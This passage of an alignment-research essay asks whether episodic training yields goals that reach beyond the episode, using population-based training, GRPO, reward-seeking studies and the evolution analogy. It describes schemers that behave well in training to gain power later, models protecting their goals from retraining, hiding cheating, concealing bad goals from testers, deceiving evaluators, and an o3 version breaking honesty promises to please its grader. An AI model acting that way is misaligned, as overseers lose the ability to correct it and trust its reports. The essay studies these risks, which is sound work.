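Krueger and colleagues found this pattern in 10 of 30 runs. In the cooperative runs they plotted, the agents cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time, and both averages stayed near −0.07. These figures are consistent because the average reward in this game is (p − 1)/2, which equals −0.07 when an agent cooperates 86 percent of the time. In the other 20 runs, the agents settled on defection. Cooperation could persist through runs of 50,000 steps, although the researchers did not prove that it would last forever.

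The researchers gave each agent an artificial memory of earning −0.5 for defecting and set its first step to follow cooperation. Without this help, every agent learned to defect. The experiment shows that a "current reward only" setting does not guarantee short-sighted behavior, but not that Q-learning usually avoids it. In the discussion of *non myopia stories*, one participant knew of no case of non-myopic behavior without an outer loop of training, and another cited this Q-learner as a counterexample.

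### Copying the better performers

In population-based training, many learners train in parallel, and an outer loop compares them at intervals. It overwrites the worst 20 percent with copies of learners from the best 20 percent, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Krueger and colleagues used the short-sighted policy-gradient algorithm for the learners and ranked them by their reward on the last step of each interval.

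The policy gradient compares two actions from the same starting point, so defecting always looks 0.5 better. The outer loop instead compares learners with different histories. A learner that cooperates 90 percent of the time averages −0.05 per step, while one that cooperates 10 percent of the time averages −0.45. The outer loop therefore tends to copy the more cooperative learner, even though the policy gradient pushes both toward defection.

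Cooperation often won in large populations. The team tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners and found more cooperation in larger populations and with shorter intervals. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy that learner before the policy gradient changes its behavior.

Carlsmith describes a simpler case, which he calls unrealistic. A developer has 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each, then keeps the agent that performs best in the last game. If agents could sacrifice reward in the early games to do better in the last one, this selection would favor agents that did so, even if the algorithm that updated them during play treated each game separately.

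A longer comparison period cannot fully explain the cooperation, because population-based training also produced it when the outer loop acted after every step. Defecting earns more than cooperating only if the agent cooperated on the previous step, and Krueger and colleagues use an example with five agents to explain how this leads to cooperation. At first all five cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over a second agent. The second agent's last action was to cooperate, so its first defection also earns 0.5, but the original defector now earns −0.5. On the next step both defectors earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so the outer loop starts copying the cooperators instead.

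To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used a policy gradient to maximize total reward over each interval. This outer loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, which supports the explanation based on longer periods. The Q-learning runs, which had no outer loop, showed that a correlation between present and past actions could also be enough to produce cooperation.

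The effect also appeared outside the prisoner's dilemma, in a test where a model had to predict two random numbers. Its best guess for each was zero, but if it guessed more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would be exactly zero in the next round. Ordinary training led to the intended guesses, but large populations with an outer loop often produced guesses that increased the error in the present round and made the next round easier to predict.

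### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever learner occupies that copy next. Cooperation then raises a competitor's reward and lowers the cooperator's ranking, much as a burrow that passes to a stranger gives the digger's genes no advantage.

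The method reduced cooperation nearly to its level in ordinary training, and none of the Q-learning agents went on to cooperate most of the time. It was less effective in the smallest populations. When there were ten learners and the outer loop acted after every step, they still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of a news service, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more likely to return if what they saw interested them. A recommender could therefore become more accurate either by predicting clicks better or by changing who used the service and what they liked.

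Twenty recommenders, compared every ten steps, became accurate faster under population-based training than under ordinary training, but they also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those trained with this outer loop caused more change than those without it if they predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly, and less change if they were below that level. Rotating the recommenders among copies of the service did not noticeably slow these changes. The researchers think rotation was unsuitable because the copies drifted apart, so a recommender that suited one might not suit the next. The simulation assumed that articles change users, so it shows only that an outer loop can amplify this effect where it exists, not how much it happens on real services.

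Designers can also try to shorten the horizon in the reward itself. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes training each step on its immediate result and on the approval of an overseer, who judges how useful the step is likely to be later. This is meant to stop an agent from learning multi-step plans that earn reward in ways its designers did not want. The overseer supplies only a forecast, like the supervisor who rewards a decision because she expects future profits. However, the method addresses plans within a task, and an outer loop that compared whole agents could still bring in effects from one task to another.

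### What happens to rewards in language-model training

Many developers train language models with an algorithm called GRPO. The model produces a group of answers, or rollouts, to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. It then makes the better answers more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula, inspired by population genetics, for how quickly a behavior grows in each batch:

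Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here Δθ is the increase in the behavior's log-weight, π is the fraction of rollouts that show it, Ā is the average normalized score of those rollouts, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. A behavior found in 20 percent of rollouts therefore gains ten times as much log-weight per batch as one with the same average score found in 2 percent.

The formula credits a behavior only with the rewards of the rollouts in which it occurs. Suppose one rollout leaves a file that raises the reward of every later rollout by 1. The file comes too late to affect the score of the rollout that created it. It also doesn't change the scores in a later group, because it raises every reward and the average by the same amount. If four rollouts would have earned 2, 3, 3 and 4, they now earn 3, 4, 4 and 5, and each is as far from the average as before. Without an outer loop, this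 kind of training therefore does not directly reinforce leaving the file.

A related equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, fitted to a single run, predicted the reward gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. That is good evidence that such equations describe much of what happens in large training runs. But the equation leaves nearly 40 percent of the variation in gains unexplained, and a small incentive that crossed episodes could easily go unnoticed in such a comparison.

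A behavior can spread for reasons other than its own effect on reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to relate a change in a trait to the trait's correlation with reproductive success. In a simple simulation with GRPO, a trait became more common when it was correlated with the quality of an action, even though the reward depended only on quality. A trait with a negative correlation became rarer, and one that never appeared in the model's actions could not spread. A beyond-episode goal might spread in the same way if models that have it happen to do better within each episode. The incentivized episode would be no longer as a result.

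### Reward-seeking and the time span of a goal

Some language models learn to seek the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, all without safety training. In one task, the model could either keep a promise to be honest or break it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when taught that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

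The later version was clearly more sensitive to the grader, but this does not show how far ahead its goals extended. A model might want approval for its own sake, or so that developers leave its goals unchanged and it can pursue them later. Højmark and colleagues state that their definition covers both. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward only in the current episode, but argues that other nearby motivations may be just as plausible. The finding may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

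Recent theory is mostly about which tendencies training favors and less about time. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Knowing the pressure behind a trait does not by itself show how late a consequence can arrive and still count. *Physics of RL* suggests, from a toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. That result concerns the range of tasks in which a strategy works, and a model that seeks reward in many tasks may still treat each one separately.

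None of these experiments directly tests whether a language model trained in episodes will give up reward in one episode to get more in a later one. A test could give a model a series of tasks and notes that carry over between them, and let it work on the notes at the expense of the current task. Language models might do this from the start, because they have learned from text by people who leave notes for one another, so researchers would need to measure whether the habit grew during training. They could then swap the notes between separately trained models and see whether the habit stopped growing.

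The 2020 experiments show that copying successful learners can make training respond to rewards beyond the current episode, but are a poor guide to how strong this effect would be in a large training run. Each agent in the prisoner's dilemma had one adjustable number, which the outer loop could overwrite as often as every step. By contrast, a company that trains five versions of a language model and releases the best one selects only once, after a great many gradient descent updates. Carlsmith expects outer loops of this kind to be much weaker than gradient descent in many cases. He thinks the same is true when researchers keep whichever algorithms work well, which is also a form of selection across episodes.

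An outer loop also needs some way for a model's actions in one episode to benefit the same model in another. If the environment resets and nothing else carries over, a model gains nothing by sacrificing reward. Human feedback could connect episodes, because the people who rate a model's answers remember earlier ones. Krueger and colleagues warn that a system trained on such feedback could improve its results by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

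## What the time horizon of selection does to the analogy with training in episodes

To argue that people care about the far future even though evolution selected them only for results within a lifetime, one has to identify something in human history that corresponds to a training episode. There are at least three candidates, and whether ordinary concern for one's family extends past the episode depends on which one is chosen.

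| What corresponds to an episode | Concern for grandchildren after one's death | Concern for the year one trillion |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | Beyond the episode | Beyond the episode |
| The longest delay at which an effect can still change gene frequencies | Within the episode | Beyond the episode |
| A period of learning within one life | Beyond the episode | Beyond the episode |

### A lifetime as the episode

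An organism's lifetime resembles a training episode, such as a game of chess, in that it has a beginning and an end. If a lifetime is the episode, a grandmother who saves money for grandchildren she won't live to see grow up has a beyond-episode goal. Such goals are very common. If selection had depended only on results within a lifetime, and most people still cared what happened to their families afterward, it would be reasonable to expect goals to routinely extend beyond the period whose results shaped them.

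But selection did depend on later results, such as the benefit of the salmon's deeper nest. Concern for descendants after one's death is therefore roughly what selection over that time span might produce, and is not an example of a goal that extends further into the future than the results that affected selection.

A defender could restrict the argument to a single round of selection, which corresponds to a single update to a model's parameters in machine learning. Neither can depend on events that have not happened yet, but this does not determine what many rounds or updates will do. Repeated selection removed the low-yolk variant, but repeated updates did not stop Krueger's policy-gradient agents from defecting.

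### The reach of selection as the episode

The selection horizon is the evolutionary equivalent of Carlsmith's incentivized episode. Its upper limit is how long selection has been running, which is a few billion years for life as a whole and the time since the mutation arose for a particular variant. If a variant appeared 50,000 years ago, effects that take longer than that cannot have influenced how common it is today. Recombination and the merging of lines of descent usually make the effective limit much shorter.

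On this matching, wanting one's grandchildren to do well is not an overshoot. Wanting one's village to do well in 500 years may not be one either, if descendants tend to stay there. In Sozou's example, a benefit to the local community still has more than a fifth of its value after 500 years. Concern for strangers on another continent in 500 years is harder to classify. Selection may act on effects that far ahead, but it gives no positive weight to the strangers, so the overshoot is in whom the person cares about.

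Concern for the future clearly overshoots selection's time horizon only when it extends past the horizon's upper limit. Carlsmith makes the same observation about machines, noting that a month-long episode is still very different from a trillion years, and that no training process on Earth can lower a model's reward because it ignores distant galaxies in the year five trillion. His version of the evolutionary premise mentions only trillion-year effects, so it is correct.

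### An objection to the incentivized episode

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's discussion of episodes called the concept confused. Carlsmith had written that training "by definition" does not directly pressure a model to have beyond-episode goals. The reader replied that a definition can specify which events influence training, but not which goals those events encourage. "Incentivizing episode" would be a better name because it makes the direction of causation clear.

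In the reader's example, developers can read a model's goals from its internal activity, and they reward signs that it cares about what happens after the episode. Every reward arrives during the episode and nothing that happens later affects training, yet the process pushes the model toward beyond-episode goals as hard as the developers can manage. The reader admitted that this case was contrived, but thought that less obvious versions might be common. A beyond-episode goal only has to be more likely in models that earn high reward, even if a model could earn it without such a goal.

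*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* expresses this kind of pressure with the Price equation. For a trait that anyone can identify from a model's outputs, the equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, ω is the factor by which an update changes that output's probability, and ΔT is the change in the trait's average level. Suppose half of a model's outputs express concern for the far future. If an update makes those outputs 1.02 times as likely and the others 0.98 times as likely, the covariance is 0.01, and the trait's average level rises from 50 to 51 percent. The calculation does not include the dates of the events the model is concerned about.

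The paper also tested the equation on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right 75 or 90 percent of the time, two of the three runs at each level ended with a model that followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Deference to the user had spread in these runs because it tended to accompany correct answers. When the hints were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, or when training included no hints, wrong hints had almost no effect by the end of training.

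The objection is right about goals, and "by definition" is too strong. Carlsmith allows that a longer-term goal might earn more reward than a shorter-term one, and he thinks it would then be more natural to say that training pushes toward the longer-term goal. His causal claim is still sound, because a consequence that comes after the last update cannot affect the model. The selection horizon is the same kind of causal limit, and it does not determine which goals will spread. For example, if people with permanent loyalties were trusted more as partners, selection could favor a concern with no end date because of alliances that benefited them within a few years.

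The reader added that the only limit we can be sure of in advance is the full length of training. Anyone who claims a shorter limit has to show that it follows from how the process works, and the same is true of anyone who claims a lifetime limit in evolution.

### Learning within a lifetime as the training run

The training process may instead correspond to learning in one person's brain. People repeat behavior that leads to pleasure or approval and avoid behavior that leads to pain. Nothing that happens after their deaths can affect what they learn, so the lifetime limit is real in this version of the analogy. Evolution then corresponds to the developers, because it produced the brain's initial wiring and the reward system that determines which experiences strengthen or weaken behavior.

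This gives the argument a true premise, and people do acquire goals that extend past their deaths. But the question has changed, because even if the brain learns only from the present, natural selection, with its much longer horizon, shaped what the brain finds rewarding. A parent's affection rewards care today, while many of the benefits come years later, some after the parent has died. That affection exists partly because of what happened to the descendants of earlier parents who felt it.

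Developers can also use forecasts to reward a model now for results they want later. Carlsmith expects this to become more common for long tasks, since there isn't time to run many year-long episodes. A model trained this way might come to care about the long-term result, or it might just learn to please whoever assesses it. Carlsmith also worries that forecasts are imprecise. A supervisor may be able to tell that a plan will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will harm other people along the way. A goal that takes account of such harm would then be hard to distinguish in training from one that ignores it.

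Some people care about the year one trillion, and affection for their children does not explain why. In an online debate about what evolution implies for AI, one participant argued that human values come from frequent feedback during life about such things as food, sex, love and revenge. Another asked how this could explain why the philosopher Nick Bostrom seems to care about the enormous value that humanity could lose by failing to use the resources of space. The first participant answered that culture explains it. It took thousands of years of cultural change for people even to develop the idea of a long future that their short lives might affect.

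If that is right, the comparison needs to include genetic selection, individual learning, and a third process in which ideas outlive the people who hold them. Language models learn from text that this third process produced, so they could pick up concern for the far future by imitation, however short their episodes are.

### What concern for the far future is evidence of

Over the whole series of rounds that produced humans, selection also depended on results beyond a single lifetime. Some people do care about times long after their deaths, and goals can reach further than the horizon of the process that produced them. But the clear examples of goals that reach further are trillion-year goals, which are much rarer than concern for descendants. The human case shows at most that a selector with a long horizon can produce goals with an even longer one, so the last step of the argument, from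 humans to AI systems trained in short episodes, loses most of its support.

That is weaker evidence about selectors with short horizons, because a long horizon may itself make distant goals more likely. Human ancestors had to raise children for many years and prepare for coming seasons. A brain that can plan over decades may need little change to think about millennia, but a model trained on five-minute tasks has had no comparable practice. Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, because the model gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them, though he calls part of this intuition hazy. If he is right, humans are an example from the long-horizon end of the range, where distant goals are easiest to produce.

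A supporter of the argument might revise its premise by replacing "a lifetime" with "a short time". Selection on many traits probably works mostly through effects in the first generation or two. If the effective horizon for human concern was about 50 years, then someone who cares about the year 3000 looks roughly twenty times further ahead. The revision is reasonable but needs evidence about the particular traits involved, including parental care, whose effects can last unusually long. Fifty years is also about 2.6 million times as long as a ten-minute episode.

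Selection may also never have produced a concern for descendants as such. Animals have drives that respond to present cues, such as a baby's cry, and no parent needs to think about when its great-grandchildren will be born. This is largely true, but it makes the human case less relevant to the argument, because if the drive never contained a time limit, someone who extends it to the distant future has not overcome one.

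Carlsmith describes a similar possibility for AI systems. A model may keep track of its work in tokens, clicks or simulated steps rather than calendar time. A goal limited to a certain number of steps could then outlast the episode, for example if training pauses or a user takes a long time to reply. This possibility does not depend on natural selection's horizon, so it supports the last step of the argument more directly than human evolution does.

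Even with the premise corrected, a trillion-year goal exceeds any span over which selection has acted. One person with such a goal proves that such goals can arise, but not that they are likely to. The goal is also recent, so selection has had little time to act on it. If people gave up having children to work for the distant future, selection would act against any genes that inclined them to do so.

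Developers can run a comparable test on purpose. If a model has learned to want gold coins for all time, developers can let it choose between coins now and more coins after the episode, then train against the second choice. Carlsmith thinks this is most promising before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands, it might choose the coins now to protect its long-term goal from modification.

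### Why evolution's horizon is long

The table lists the three conditions that let natural selection respond to late effects. Training meets only some of them, depending on how developers set it up.

| Setting | Something heritable outlasts the actor | Later copies meet earlier effects | Carriers gain over competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Yes, the genes | Often | Yes, if descendants inherit the effects or stay near them |
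| Isolated episodes with a full reset | Yes, the model's parameters | No | No |
| Episodes with shared files or surroundings | Yes | Yes | Often not, because competing answers share the effects |
| Developers choosing among models | Yes | Only if something carries over between episodes | Yes, if each model meets mainly its own earlier effects |
| AI systems designing successors | Yes, parts of the design | Yes | Yes, if better successors receive more resources |

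A model's parameters persist more completely than an animal's genes, because the whole set carries over from one episode to the next. A full reset removes the contact between episodes.

A shared environment restores the contact, but it may not favor the model's helpful tendencies. If several copies of a model work on one codebase and each earns a reward for its own subtask, a copy that neglects its subtask to help another earns less. The copy it helped earns more, but this reinforces whatever that copy was doing, which may not have included helping. Among animals, the same sacrifice for a sister can spread a gene for helping, because her extra offspring may carry the gene no matter how she came to have them.

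Contact between episodes can even work against beyond-episode goals. Some developers train a model to report, in a separate episode, whether it cheated on its main task. A model that cared about rewards in many future episodes might hide the cheating to keep the loophole open. It would then earn a low reward for the report, and training would discourage whatever had led it to lie.

### What selection by behavior favors

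The behavioral selection model, a framework from 2025, treats an AI system's decisions as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it produces leads the training process to strengthen it. To predict which patterns will last, one draws a diagram of causes and effects from a pattern's actions to its influence on the system once the system is in use. The more a pattern's actions contribute to that influence, the fitter the pattern is.

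Motives with very different time spans can do well by this standard. A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to causing selection, such as reward. A schemer wants something that selection makes possible, such as power many years from now, and behaves well in training to get it. A system may also have several narrower motives, such as passing software tests and pleasing users, that together earn a high reward. If all three behave identically during training, they earn the same reward. Which motives the model ends up with then depends on other influences, such as which are simpler to represent, which need less reasoning, and what the model learned from text beforehand.

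Goals can also cover less time than the episode. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical system that seeks the best return on each action and ignores the rest of the episode. In typical cases it would behave like a system that seeks reward over the whole episode, but it might be less likely to try to take over. Such a system resembles the animal that craves sugar.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* provides some evidence for the general approach. It reports that measurements made before reinforcement learning began were enough to predict whether a particular misbehavior would become more or less common under different reward functions. Those predictions were about visible behavior, so they did not test whether two models that behave alike have goals with different horizons.

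Developers also select among finished models, and this can favor longer-term goals. Suppose they credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model whose only goal is reward accepts, and the developers may then retrain or discard it. A model with the goal of influencing events after its release has a reason to refuse. Repeated testing is meant to favor well-behaved models, but it could also favor models that conceal bad goals if the developers can't tell the two apart.

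One of the framework's authors has since emphasized that it leaves out reflection and cultural change, which may be the main sources of an AI system's motives. This is a serious omission for the comparison with humans, because reflection and culture are also the most likely sources of human concern for the far future.

### Reward within the episode and beyond it

A 2026 analysis applied similar reasoning to models that want reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward seeker cares only about reward in the current episode. A beyond-episode reward seeker cares about reward for a larger "self", such as all copies running on the same parameters. A model might pick up this idea of a larger self in earlier training, because the text it learns from usually refers to an AI system by one name, as if all its copies were one individual.

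The analysis argued that reinforcement learning tends to favor on-episode reward seekers, especially when episodes interact. A model that cares about other episodes wastes effort thinking about them and sometimes gives up reward in the current episode for their sake. Its motive would also need only a small change to become an on-episode one, because both motives target reward. But if episodes are well isolated, caring about other episodes may put the model at almost no disadvantage, and the motive could survive. A more capable model might also notice that training could change its motive, and behave like an on-episode reward seeker to protect it.

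| Type of reward seeker | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, and protects its goal from training | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, and does not protect its goal | 20% |

These tentative estimates apply only to models of these three types released in the near future, and don't cover how likely a model is to seek reward in the first place. They rest on judgments about how well such models could protect their goals, how easily training could change their sense of self, and how much episodes will interact. Together they put the chance of a beyond-episode goal at 45 percent, without relying on human evolution.

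Rohin Shah, who leads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, expects models to have short-term goals by default. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers might run reinforcement learning over a week or a month at most, but not over a year. He thinks the natural prediction is that a model will take whatever opportunities it finds to raise its score over about that period. To have a motive for taking over the world, it would need a goal with a significantly longer horizon. Shah accepts that a model trained to deceive on short tasks might also deceive in pursuit of longer-term goals, but he sees no argument that this is likely.

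Shah's prediction assumes that a goal's horizon will roughly follow the length of the episode. Carlsmith's suggestion that goals have no time limits by default directly challenges this assumption, but the human precedent does not, because the process that produced humans did not have a one-month horizon.

### AI systems that design their successors

A long selection horizon would return if AI systems designed the systems that replaced them. Harris modeled this process mathematically. Each program proposes new programs with certain probabilities, and its fitness is the amount of computing power humans decide to give its descendants. No program appears twice, so the history forms an endlessly branching tree.

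The immediate fitness of a program does not determine its long-run success in this model. What matters is its lineage exponent:

gₙ = lim(s→∞) Zₙ(s)^(1/s)

Zₙ(s) is the total size of program n's lineage after s generations, starting from one unit of the program. The exponent is the geometric mean, across generations, of the lineage's average fitness. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

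| Generations | Size of A's lineage | Size of B's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 |

A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2. Harris proves that if one group of programs has a higher long-run exponent than all the others together, its share of the population approaches 100 percent. A descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes the descendant's. Any branch whose exponent falls below the original program's therefore shrinks to a negligible share, even if it grows quickly for a while. If two exponents are equal, smaller differences decide the outcome.

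This long horizon does not guarantee that programs improve. If every program designs a single successor worse than itself, fitness can fall toward zero. Harris finds that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy makes only identical copies from then on. Harris calls the second condition η-locking.

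Under the same conditions, selection can also favor deception. If fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and its success at deceiving human evaluators, and successors inherit the two independently, selection drives both to their highest reachable levels. Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective, automated tests. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but deceiving people would no longer bring them more computing power.

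The model assigns programs fitness and successors, but not goals. Program B's lineage takes over whether B has the goal of helping its distant descendants or just happens to design good ones. A selection horizon of many generations would therefore not by itself give an AI system a goal with an equally long horizon.

Harris also leaves out communication between programs, strategic behavior and the merging of code from different lineages. Such merging could shorten the horizon considerably. If each new system combined parts from several earlier ones, a part could become separated from the successes or failures it had caused, just as recombination separates a mutator from the mutations it produces.
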